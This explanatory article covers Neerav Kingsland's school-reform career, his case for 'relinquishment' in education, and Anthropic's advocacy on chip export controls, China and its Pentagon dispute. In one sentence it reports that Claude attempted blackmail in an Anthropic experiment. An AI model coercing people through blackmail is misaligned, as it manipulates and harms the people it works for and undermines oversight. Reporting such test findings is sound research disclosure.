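# Neerav Kingsland and Anthropic's positions on AI regulation and export controls

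## Who is Neerav Kingsland, and what has he done at Anthropic?

Neerav Kingsland is a business executive at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude family of AI models. Before moving into AI, he worked in American school reform, where he helped lead the rebuilding of New Orleans's public schools after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and later managed education giving for two very rich donors. The best evidence about his work at Anthropic is *Neerav Kingsland*, a short, undated speaker biography from MWC Barcelona, a trade conference for the mobile phone industry. It lists his title as Chief Business Officer.

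Anthropic develops AI models and sells access to them. It is preparing to sell shares to the public, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out its unusual legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so it has to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Once the share sale is complete, the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder questions through a company of their own. Kingsland is not a co-founder. The seven co-founders all left the rival company OpenAI in 2020, according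 to an organisation chart of Anthropic in The Information's *OpenAI’s Light Balance Sheet Could Face a Hard Look Before IPO*, last updated in May 2026.

Anthropic builds frontier models, which are AI models among the most capable at a given time, and many proposed AI laws target the few companies that do this. Export controls are government rules on which goods, software or technology may go to which foreign countries or persons. In AI, the main dispute is over the advanced chips that developers need to train and run their models. Kingsland's earlier career centred on charter schools, which independent organisations run with public money under contracts that the authorities can end if results are poor.

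### New Orleans and the donors

Kingsland moved to New Orleans at 18 to attend Tulane University, according to Ed Post, a website run by education activists. He later earned a law degree at Yale. The Org, a site that collects company organisation charts, also lists a research job at the Tibetan Justice Center, a legal internship at the Special Court for Sierra Leone and a firm called Kingsland Consulting, all without dates. Of his publicly listed roles before Anthropic, the internship is the closest to international affairs.

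He then joined the founding team of New Schools for New Orleans, a nonprofit that coordinated education advocacy and philanthropy in the city after the hurricane, and eventually became its chief executive. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Netflix CEO's $100-million education fund avoid big-donor pitfalls?* instead calls him the nonprofit's former chief strategy officer. He may well have held that post first, but the dates for both are hard to establish. While there, he helped build a school system in which more than 90% of students attended charter schools.

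The first firm date in Kingsland's career is 15 July 2015, when the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2015) announced that he had joined as a senior education fellow to oversee its work on primary and secondary schools. The foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, is the philanthropy of the Texas donor John Arnold and his wife. By then it had committed about $50 million to schools in New Orleans and supported the work of New Schools for New Orleans, the organisation Kingsland came from. His job was to take the New Orleans approach elsewhere, and in the announcement he called it "my personal mission to help other cities create high-performing schools".

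Six months later he took on a second donor. In January 2016 Reed Hastings, Netflix's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, announced on Facebook a $100 million education fund, the Hastings Fund, set up through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. EdSurge's *Netflix’s CEO Just Launched a $100 Million Education Fund* (2016) named Kingsland, still a fellow at the Arnold Foundation, as the person who would manage it. EdWeek Market Brief's *Netflix CEO Reed Hastings Pledges Big Contribution to Education* gave his title as chief executive. The fund's first gifts, totaling $1.5 million, went to the United Negro College Fund and the Hispanic Foundation of Silicon Valley to help Black and Latino students through college. Hastings was better known as a backer of charter schools, and had once been president of California's state board of education.

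The two jobs overlapped. Ed Post lists both as current, and Kingsland was still leading the Arnold Foundation's education giving in July 2018. That month, he and several colleagues used money from both donors to fund one organisation.

### The City Fund

Kingsland announced The City Fund on his blog on 31 July 2018 and named the Arnold Foundation and the Hastings Fund as its "anchor funders". Chalkbeat's *With big names and $200 million, a new group is forming* (2018) listed the others involved. Kevin Huffman had been Tennessee's education chief, and Chris Barbic had run the state district that Huffman helped create for failing schools. David Harris had led an Indianapolis nonprofit called The Mind Trust. Ethan Gray was president of Education Cities, which brought together local groups with similar aims in two dozen cities.

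They shared an idea that school reformers call the portfolio model. Families choose among schools, and each school decides how to operate. An oversight body handles common functions such as enrolment, lets schools with good results (mostly test scores) expand, and closes the weak ones or hands them to new managers. Some of these schools are charters, and others stay inside the school district while a nonprofit runs them.

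People familiar with the City Fund's plans told Chalkbeat that it would give money to a local nonprofit in each city, take seats on the nonprofit's board, and advise it on strategy. The City Fund did not plan to run schools. The local nonprofit, which people in the field sometimes call a "quarterback", would make grants to promising schools, help start groups that influence school board elections, and press for new policies. In an early presentation, the founders said they hoped to reach every city in America eventually.

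The presentation put the total City Fund had raised at more than $200 million, but in December 2018 the group disclosed $189 million, of which it had spent $15 million across seven cities. Chalkbeat's *A major new player in education giving* (2020) reported that by February 2020 the group had raised $225 million, largely from Hastings and Arnold, and had made more than $110 million in grants. RootEd, a Denver nonprofit, received $21 million, and a Baton Rouge group received $13.49 million. Two of the large grants went to organisations that City Fund partners had once led: $18 million to Harris's Mind Trust and $7 million to Kingsland's New Schools for New Orleans. Many of the large grants paid for general running costs instead of particular projects. Janelle Scott, an education professor at Berkeley, saw them as "an attempt at institution building".

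The City Fund also created a political arm, Public School Allies, which raised $15 million from Hastings and Arnold to support candidates for state and local office. The local teachers' union was often on the other side in races where the group got involved. Kingsland therefore brought some experience of fairly combative politics to Anthropic, though it concerned who should run schools. He did not publicize this work much. In 2020 he declined Chalkbeat's request for an interview and answered questions by email, writing that the fund's goal was "100% great public schools". He wrote at some length elsewhere about how government should oversee those schools.

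The date Kingsland left City Fund is unclear. Chalkbeat called him a partner in 2020, and The Org still lists him as managing partner. That listing is almost certainly out of date, since Education Next's *The Education Exchange* introduces Marlon Marshall as City Fund's chief executive and Kingsland has clearly moved to another company.

### Chief Business Officer

After his education work, or perhaps during the last of it, Kingsland coached founders of AI safety start-ups. AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The MWC Barcelona biography covers this coaching in one clause and doesn't name the founders or companies, but it suggests that he already knew people in the field before he joined Anthropic, one of its largest employers.

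His starting date at Anthropic is also uncertain. He was still a partner at The City Fund in February 2020, the year Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, so he was not there at the beginning. A short search found no other Anthropic title for him, earlier or later, and no statement by him on AI, AI regulation, export controls or national security. The search did not cover his blog, social media accounts or podcasts. He launched a $200 million organisation on the blog, so it is an obvious place to look for his views on AI.

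Kingsland's duties at Anthropic are clear only in outline. He "has led efforts in fundraising, sales, and partnerships", according to MWC Barcelona. These jobs are closely connected at a company that builds frontier models. Training a model costs a great deal before it earns anything, so the company needs investors. It also needs businesses that will pay to use the model, and some of these businesses are also investors.

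Anthropic's *SKT Partnership Announcement* (2023) describes an agreement with SK Telecom, the largest mobile operator in Korea, which became both a commercial partner and a strategic investor in August 2023. The two companies agreed to fine-tune a version of Anthropic's language model for telecoms firms, which means training an existing model further on specialised material. They wanted it to handle customer service, marketing and sales in several languages, including Korean, English and Japanese. The agreement brought Anthropic money, a customer and a route into the telecoms industry. It is an example of the kind of work described in Kingsland's biography, but it is not evidence that he negotiated the deal.

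Other executives have since taken over much of this work. Anthropic (2024) announced on 21 May that Krishna Rao, previously chief financial officer of the retailer Fanatics Commerce, would become its chief financial officer, responsible for financial strategy and operations. Muppidi, Pau and Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s CFO Wields Power Behind the Scenes*, credit Rao with steering the company through $60 billion in funding and complicated deals for computing power. Anthropic has also described an international leadership group under Paul Smith that drives its enterprise sales worldwide, with separate heads for the Americas, for Japan, and for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. When it announced the group, Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, up from fewer than 1,000 two years earlier.

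Kingsland probably held his broad commercial role mainly in the company's earlier years. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in December 2023, when one person could plausibly lead fundraising, sales and partnerships all at once. By May 2026 it had around 3,000, and specialists held those jobs separately. This is an inference from other people's appointments, so Kingsland could have kept the partnerships role, or the whole title, throughout.

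Kingsland has a long working relationship with Reed Hastings, who was on Anthropic's board of directors by May 2026, according to The Information. Kingsland previously managed Hastings's fund, and Hastings sat on The City Fund's board. It is unclear whether Kingsland had anything to do with Hastings joining Anthropic's board. Their relationship is a possible channel of influence, but it is not evidence that Kingsland has used it that way.

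### Who holds the policy posts

People other than Kingsland have spoken for Anthropic to governments. Michael Sellitto has been its head of global affairs since June 2022, according to The Org's *Michael Sellitto*. He had previously been director for cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council, which advises the US president on security, and special assistant to the deputy secretary of state. Immediately before joining Anthropic, he was founding deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Tarun Chhabra have both testified for the company.

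In August 2026 Anthropic created a more senior post, chief global affairs officer, and appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, usually known as Tino, to lead policy, international engagement and relations with governments worldwide. He is the first to hold the title, so Kingsland did not hold it before him. The title is easy to confuse with Sellitto's, which is several years older. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how Cuéllar and Sellitto will divide the work.

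Cuéllar is a far more public figure than Sellitto or Kingsland. He was a justice of the Supreme Court of California, where he wrote opinions on subjects including technology and privacy, and then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution. He has worked in the White House and federal agencies under three presidents, and sat on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board. He also helped lead California's Frontier AI Working Group, so he took part in the debate over state AI law before he joined a company with a stake in it.

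Kingsland's move into the job was slightly awkward because he came from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose main virtue is supposed to be its independence from the company. He had been a trustee since January 2026 and stepped down to become an executive. Anthropic said the Trust would choose his successor in the normal way.

Cuéllar reports to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, and his duties include relations with the US government. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* described those relations as deeply strained when he arrived, with the company on a Pentagon blacklist and in a fight over exports. In the announcement, he said, "Democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances".

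## What has Kingsland argued about how government should regulate?

Kingsland's published views on regulation are about schools. In blog posts, interviews and a long guide for city officials, mostly from 2011 to 2015, he argued that government should stop running schools and concentrate on regulating the organisations that run them. He called this relinquishment. His main evidence came from New Orleans, where he was not a neutral observer because he was helping to lead the changes at the time.

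Kingsland already wanted "government that regulates rather than operates" when Sara Mead interviewed him for *Neerav Kingsland, Chief Strategy Officer, New Schools New Orleans* (2011), before he called the idea "relinquishment". He introduced the name in January 2012, in a five-part open letter on the Education Week blog of Rick Hess, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The first part, *An Open Letter to Urban Superintendents in the United States of America* (2012), divided superintendents into Reformers, who try to improve government-run schools, and Relinquishers, who hand power to parents and educators. Kingsland used the noun "relinquishment" a day later. He claimed little originality for the idea and pointed readers to earlier work by Bryan Hassel, an education consultant.

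### Why government should stop running schools

Kingsland thought no central office knows enough to write rules that suit every child. *How to Create a Charter District* (2012) says a superintendent who tries will "mandate mediocrity" at best. He also objected to monopoly. When a city has a single, badly run employer of teachers, he argued in *Why Charter Districts Can Work* (2012), unions respond with thick contracts, which he didn't blame them for. A single employer also tends to impose a single way of teaching, so nobody finds out whether another would work better.

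A district could instead keep its schools and give principals more freedom. John Thompson, an Oklahoma City teacher who usually disagreed with Kingsland, favoured roughly this in a joint post (Thompson and Kingsland, 2012). Kingsland answered that freedom on those terms "feels more Orwellian than empowering". He wanted schools to be legally separate, presumably because a district that grants freedom can also take it back. In *Straight-Up Conversation*, Hess (2014) asked him to define relinquishment. Kingsland began with schools "structurally separate from the government", usually nonprofit charter schools. Parents would choose among them, and government would regulate performance and equity.

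He thought the same principle worked in other industries, where entrepreneurs create a market and government then writes laws and sets up regulators to oversee it. One of his examples was Jimmy Carter's deregulation of the railroads, which he described as relinquishing a "government operated freight system". That description is mostly wrong, because private companies already owned the freight railroads, apart from Conrail in the Northeast. Carter loosened the government's control over their prices and contracts. The example therefore supports lighter regulation, which is not what Kingsland proposed for schools.

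His examples did not include artificial intelligence, though in a 2013 interview, Education Next's *By the Company It Keeps*, he called it "the next major disruption in humanity", after language, farming, industry and information. He did not discuss how government should regulate it.

### What government keeps

Relinquishment leaves government with a lot to do. *New Orleans-Style Education Reform* (Brinson, Boast and colleagues, 2012), a guide that Kingsland co-wrote, describes a charter district as "a highly regulated market". Government approves each operator's plan before a school opens and sets the targets the school must meet. It collects the results and publishes them in a form parents can easily read, such as letter grades. Schools grow or close depending on those results, as in the portfolio model that The City Fund later promoted.

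Kingsland listed New Orleans's equity rules, which were fairly detailed, in a 2015 forum in Education Next. Elementary schools could reserve up to half their seats for neighbourhood children, while high schools had no geographic boundaries. Open-enrolment schools with space had to admit students at any time of year, and schools followed a common expulsion policy. Selective schools could still use admission tests. Kingsland disagreed with two colleagues in Washington, D.C., who wanted charter schools to be free to refuse students midyear. He argued that charters should not get easier rules than district schools, and that a city could change its rules to suit local values without going back to running schools itself.

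He was less sure about testing. He told Thompson's readers that the libertarian in him wanted to give parents information and let the market work, but he knew of research showing that parents are often unaware of the poor performance of schools they are loyal to. If parents were good judges of schools, government would have much less reason to close any. He supported annual tests "for now", though he worried that they made schools cover material shallowly. Test scores largely decide which schools fail, so his case for a strong regulator depends on a measure he had doubts about.

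Kingsland also expected regulators to fail sometimes. He cited Ohio as a warning of what happens when government approves weak charter schools and then leaves them open. He told Hess (2012), in *Straight Up Conversation*, that the change was like the end of communism, which could produce a Poland or a Russian oligarchy. He admitted that New Orleans had approved some schools it should have rejected.

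Kingsland argued for expanding charter schools slowly. *The 5% Rule and The 5 Year Rule* (2012) proposed that a city new to charters convert about 5% of its schools each year, ideally replacing the worst 5%. That meant about four schools a year in Newark and 34 in Chicago. After five years, the city would review the results and stop expanding the charter sector if it was doing worse than the district's schools. A city that passed each review could speed up and reach 90% in 13 years.

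Before the hurricane, five of New Orleans's 127 schools were charters. By the end of the following school year, 18 of the 25 open schools were. Charter growth later settled at 5.6 percentage points a year, but by then more than half of students were already in charters. Kingsland's evidence therefore comes from a city where most of the shift to charters happened very quickly, after the hurricane had emptied it.

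### How a school changed hands

In 2003 Louisiana created the Recovery School District, a state body that could take over failing schools. After the hurricane, the legislature passed Act 35, which broadened the definition of a failing school. Buras reports in *New Orleans Education Reform* that the state could take over 107 of the city's 128 schools under the new definition, compared with 13 under the old one. The state education board decided who could open charters, and at first it approved only six of 44 applicants. The Recovery School District ran many of the remaining schools itself.

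Walter L. Cohen High School is one example of a handover. According to Diane Ravitch's blog, a prominent source of criticism of charter schools, the state official who headed the Recovery School District fired the principal and several teachers two months into the school year and announced that a charter chain called Future Is Now would take over. Students protested and asked for the staff back, money to repair the building, and a full report on the chain's test scores, suspensions and dropout record.

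Kingsland described the normal process more favourably in a 2013 column, *Neerav Kingsland on School Closures*. A charter operator got three to four years to show that it could serve children, and if it failed, another replaced it. He called this "transformation" and preferred it to shutting schools, as Chicago had just done with about 50. In his account, bad schools drive families away, half-empty buildings lose money, and the district ends up closing the schools anyway. New Orleans was replacing the bottom 5 to 10% of its schools each year, and he expected that to fall to 2 or 3%. His favourite example was Woodson Elementary, where he had tutored in 1999 and seen "no instruction going on". By 2013 the charter network KIPP ran it, and he called it one of the city's best schools.

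Charter operators also lost schools. Education Next's *Next for Neerav, NSNO, and NOLA* counted 40 schools that closed or passed to a charter operator between 2008 and 2014, and 12 charters that closed for poor performance.

### Did it work?

The schools started from a very low base. *20 Years of Reinvention* (Langhorne and Canter, 2025) reports that before the hurricane, almost two-thirds of students attended failing schools and half dropped out. Kingsland often cited the fall in the share of students in failing schools, but the size of that fall depends heavily on how failing is defined. The share fell from 62% to 10% in six years by the state's 2005 definition, but from 78% to 40% by the stricter 2011 definition.

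He also relied on comparisons between charter schools and traditional ones. In *The Proof is in the Etouffe* (2012), he reviewed studies of 12 cities and found that charters did better in nine and about the same in three. Outside New Orleans, charters in the cities where they did better taught fewer than 10% of students, so these studies provide little evidence about converting a whole city. For New Orleans, he cited a study that his own organisation had commissioned from CREDO, a Stanford centre. It found that 48% of the city's charters outperformed traditional schools, compared with 17% of charters in an earlier study of 16 states.

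Better evidence came from Douglas Harris and colleagues at the Education Research Alliance for New Orleans, at Tulane University. They compared the change in New Orleans's test scores with the change in other Louisiana districts damaged by the 2005 hurricanes. This comparison accounts for statewide trends and some of the storm disruption, although New Orleans suffered more than most places and many of its residents never came back. The estimated gain was 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, which Ed Post, in its biography of Kingsland, calls "previously unseen in city-based reform". A gain of that size would move a median student to between the 58th and 66th percentiles. Later work by the same group also found gains in high school graduation and college entry.

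The gains are large, but it is less clear that relinquishment caused them, because the city also got new teachers, federal grants and a lot of philanthropy. A study quoted on Diane Ravitch's blog found that total spending rose after the reforms and that charter schools spent more on administration than traditional districts did, which weakens Kingsland's case against central bureaucracy.

In *Part III* (2013), another guest post for Hess, Kingsland wrote that evidence from New Orleans was "of questionable external validity" and that relinquishment needed trials in a handful of other cities. He still thought it had "high upside and little downside". In an open letter quoted in Ultican's *Destroy Public Education, Version 2.0* (2018), Jay Greene of the University of Arkansas told the donor John Arnold that his foundation did not seem to hold its education strategy to the standard of proof it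 promoted elsewhere.

### The objections and his replies

Many critics cared less about test scores than about who had made the decisions. Buras writes that while most residents were still displaced, the governor suspended the rule that a school's staff and parents had to vote before it could become a charter. In his guide, Kingsland openly justifies going around local politics on the grounds that a superintendent who answers to an elected board is usually in the weakest position to force change. He replied to critics that parents gained power because they could choose a school. He also cited a 2014 survey in which 82% of voters wanted the state's intervention to continue for at least two more years.

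That is decent evidence that people liked the results, but choosing among schools gives parents no say over which schools exist. Kingsland seems to have recognized this problem. He wrote in 2013 that elites drove the fight for school choice at least as much as families in bad schools did, and that he did not know what kind of body should oversee such a system. Louisiana settled the question in 2016 with Act 91, which required the state to return the schools to the elected Orleans Parish School Board by July 2018, as Ed Post's *No Idea Too Radical* explains. The board now opens and closes schools under strict criteria, while state law protects each school's control over staffing and curriculum.

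The mass dismissal of teachers caused more lasting anger. The district fired almost all of its 7,000 employees, according to Education Week (2015), though Buras puts the number at 7,500. An opinion piece in The Maroon, Loyola University's student newspaper, says 71% of the educators dismissed were African American. Buras argues the firings created a teacher shortage, which recruiters then filled with mostly white and inexperienced newcomers. Kingsland's guide says the school board had no students and little money, so it had to end the contracts. It also credits veteran local educators with leading the first wave of charter schools. Both accounts could be true, since the board may have been unable to pay its teachers that winter, but the state's takeover also removed most of the schools that could have rehired them under the old contract. When Hess asked about the charge that the reforms were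 racist, Kingsland rejected it but said parents had good reason to be suspicious.

On disabled students, he cited CREDO's finding that children with special needs gained nearly two extra months of learning a year, and noted that the city's expulsion rate was below the state average. Test gains describe only the students a school has admitted and kept. They do not show whether it turned others away or gave disabled students the help they needed. When he left his organisation in 2014, it still listed special education among the services that needed to improve. Critics also objected to harsh discipline. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Access Denied* describes staff handcuffing children to furniture over minor offences. Replying to a different critic in Education Next, Kingsland defended strict schools by arguing that parents chose them, noting that Sci Academy was the city's third most popular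 choice for ninth grade. Popularity can justify rules such as quiet hallways, but it can't excuse the conduct that the Center describes, which government should stop under his own theory.

His answer on wealthy donors was the least satisfying. Ultican complained that Hastings and Arnold were using private fortunes to end local control of schools, partly through a foundation whose gifts outsiders could not trace. Kingsland had told Hess in 2012 that philanthropy should pay for early experiments and the state should cover the long-run cost. Asked who held New Schools for New Orleans to account, he said it was "morally accountable" to the city's students, but that in practice "we're accountable to where we get money from".

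This matters because the nonprofit helped the Recovery School District develop its strategy while also funding charter schools that the district would judge. The nonprofit's guide says it took on "many government-related functions". The arrangement carries an obvious risk of regulatory capture, where regulation is shaped to serve the companies it is meant to restrain, even though the organisations here were mostly nonprofits. Kingsland told Mead that his partners in government were "largely aligned" with his organisation's vision, and he presented this as an advantage.

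## What has Anthropic argued about chip exports, China and national security?

Critics also accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, often because it keeps asking the US government to restrict sales of AI chips to China. Kingsland does not publicly argue for these restrictions. The company's main public advocates for them are Dario Amodei, its chief executive; Jack Clark, who was its head of policy when he testified to Congress in 2025; and Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, who previously coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden.

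### Why chips

The argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that an AI model's performance improves predictably with its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a submission to the Commerce Department, notes that the computing power behind notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months since 2010. On this view, a country that can't get enough advanced chips will fall behind even if its engineers are excellent.

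The United States and its allies dominate the supply of those chips. American firms design them, Taiwan makes most of the best ones, and the Netherlands and Japan supply much of the machinery. In a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra said hardware would be the American advantage "for the next several years". He thought China already had the talent, electricity and money but lacked the chips.

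Anthropic expects export controls to widen America's lead, because China would stay at a fixed technical threshold while American chips kept improving. In its submission, Anthropic estimated that by 2027, training a model on the older chips could cost ten times as much. It also expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or 2027, so even a lead of a few years seemed very valuable.

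Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a House committee on China that America should want that lead because AI built under authoritarian governments would inevitably carry their values. He also doubted that Chinese developers would manage the technology's risks. Anthropic had asked an updated version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. R1 refused only four, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. The gap in safeguards is real, but it reflects one company's choices, and Clark also told the committee that Claude had attempted blackmail in one of Anthropic's own experiments.

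The evidence that controls slow China down is decent but not conclusive. In its submission, Anthropic cites the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 American labs had increased their training compute about fivefold each year and Chinese labs only threefold. At those rates, the American advantage grows by two-thirds every year. But the slowdown began before the broad chip controls of October 2022, perhaps because of earlier restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei. Anthropic also points out that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip delivers half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. This inefficiency matters less in a country with plenty of electricity, and Clark told Congress that China was expanding its supply rapidly. Better evidence comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who has named the chip embargo as his main constraint.

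### From the H20 to the H200

In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened so it could legally sell it in China. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* gives the technical reason. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text. It had become useful for building models as well as running them because labs had begun to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens the better ones. The administration restricted the H20 in April and reversed the decision that summer.

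Anthropic's larger proposal concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, most other countries fell into Tier 2 and faced some limits, and adversaries such as China faced strict controls in Tier 3. Anthropic strongly supported the rule and summarised the changes it wanted in Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025):

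- Tier 2 countries with secure data centres could get more chips if they signed agreements with the US government to prevent smuggling.
- The government would review smaller orders. Tier 2 buyers could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and a smuggler could place several orders just under the limit. Anthropic did not propose a new number.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, would get more money.

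The agreements would have loosened the rule for trusted countries, and the lower threshold would have tightened it for the whole tier. Anthropic also urged the administration not to pause the rule, because Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

Nvidia had attacked Anthropic's submission within days. As examples of how smugglers worked, Anthropic had mentioned processors hidden in a prosthetic baby bump and others packed with live lobsters. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who mocked the idea that anyone smuggled "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" this way. Anthropic cited press reports of both incidents in its footnotes, but only the lobster shipment supports its case, because it contained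 Nvidia graphics processors. The woman with the fake pregnancy was carrying more than 200 Intel processors of the kind used in ordinary desktop computers.

Another of Anthropic's examples is weak because the chips involved were worth so little. The submission describes a "major smuggling operation" that sent 53,000 banned chips to China through South Korea, but those chips were worth $12 million in total, or about $226 each. By Anthropic's figures, an H100 cost more than $23,000. A case in Singapore is much more serious: according to Anthropic, prosecutors there alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Smuggling was probably a large problem, but Anthropic chose some poor examples of it.

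The Trump administration had not settled what Nvidia could sell to China when Chhabra prepared testimony for a Senate subcommittee in late 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* reports that he praised the administration for keeping Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips out of China and urged it to also refuse sales of the H200, which comes close to them in performance. He wanted allies to match American limits on chipmaking machines. He also warned that Chinese companies could get around controls on physical chips by renting computing power through cloud services or setting up subsidiaries in other countries. Chhabra, who had been a technology official in the Biden administration, said that it had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

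### Do controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks export controls help Huawei because Nvidia's rivals gain revenue and experience in any market Nvidia stays out of. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2025 that American absence "will not stop demand" and that Huawei was already building AI data centres in other countries.

Chhabra answered in the ChinaTalk interview that China had decided years ago, after the first Trump administration acted against Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, that it could not rely on American technology whatever Washington did next. He described a pattern across many industries in which China buys a product until it can make it, pushes out the American supplier, and then competes for the world market. He saw almost no chance of stopping this in chips, so he wanted to use the years before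 it happened.

This is a good reply to the claim that continued sales would keep China dependent. But Chhabra also accepted that a determined state could probably learn to work without Nvidia's software, as Anthropic and Google had already done by training models on other chips. That would shorten the period in which controls are useful, so most of the disagreement is about timing. The controls are justified if AI becomes decisive for national power before China can make good chips in quantity, but if that takes fifteen years, they may mainly have given Huawei a protected home market.

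Despite Chhabra's advice, President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Amodei objected the next month at the World Economic Forum in Davos, comparing the sales to giving nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is overstated, since chips, unlike warheads, have many peaceful uses. The remark carried some commercial risk for Anthropic, because Nvidia had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in the company.

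### Models, Congress and money

Anthropic discussed access to AI models as well as chips in a May 2026 paper on the years before 2028. Public discussion linked the two subjects that July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights, which anyone could download. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked above most American models. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of breaking its rules through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another.

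Some in the industry blamed Anthropic for the administration's growing hostility to open models. *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amodei denied lobbying for a ban and maintained that he objected to selling chips to China. Kimi K3 still complicates his case, because Clark had put DeepSeek's R1 about six months behind the American frontier in 2025, and a growing hardware advantage should have widened that gap. Amodei could reply that distillation and the H20 sales both helped China catch up. That may be true, but it would also mean that chip controls protect less of the lead than Anthropic first suggested.

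By September Anthropic was backing three bills in Congress, which Curi (2026) describes in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress and wait for a review before licensing exports of sensitive chips to adversary countries. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, asked lawmakers to strip all three from the annual defence bill, and Anthropic quit the group. Six months earlier, the group had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

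In 2025, Nvidia accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times made a similar charge in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), after Amodei published an article calling for more measures against China. Both accusers have obvious interests of their own, but Anthropic does stand to gain from export controls. Its Chinese competitors would have fewer chips. Anthropic also said in its own submission that a shortage of chips was limiting American labs, so American companies might buy the chips that Nvidia can't sell in China.

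Anthropic's motives are probably mixed, since self-interest alone does not explain its position. Google and OpenAI would also benefit from weaker Chinese rivals, yet their trade group opposed the bills, and Anthropic has repeatedly annoyed an important investor and the White House over this issue. The commercial benefit is a good reason to check Anthropic's evidence carefully, as with the baby bump, but it doesn't make the argument about computing power wrong.

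### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic wanted the American military to use more AI, and for most of 2025 it was a favoured supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the facts that neither side disputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would use deadly force without human control.

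In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that lawmakers had not anticipated, so a use could be lawful and still be an abuse.

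The Pentagon's objection was mainly about authority. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. That is a reasonable principle, since an elected government should decide how its army fights. But Anthropic's limits were only contract terms, which it had no technical means of enforcing, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

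Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for companies that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services, on the grounds that they were essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day at 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on non-military work.

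Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. Judge Lin decided the California case largely in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond first. Officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, and nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The government's remaining justification was its distrust of Anthropic, which it blamed on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, despite portraying the company as a saboteur.

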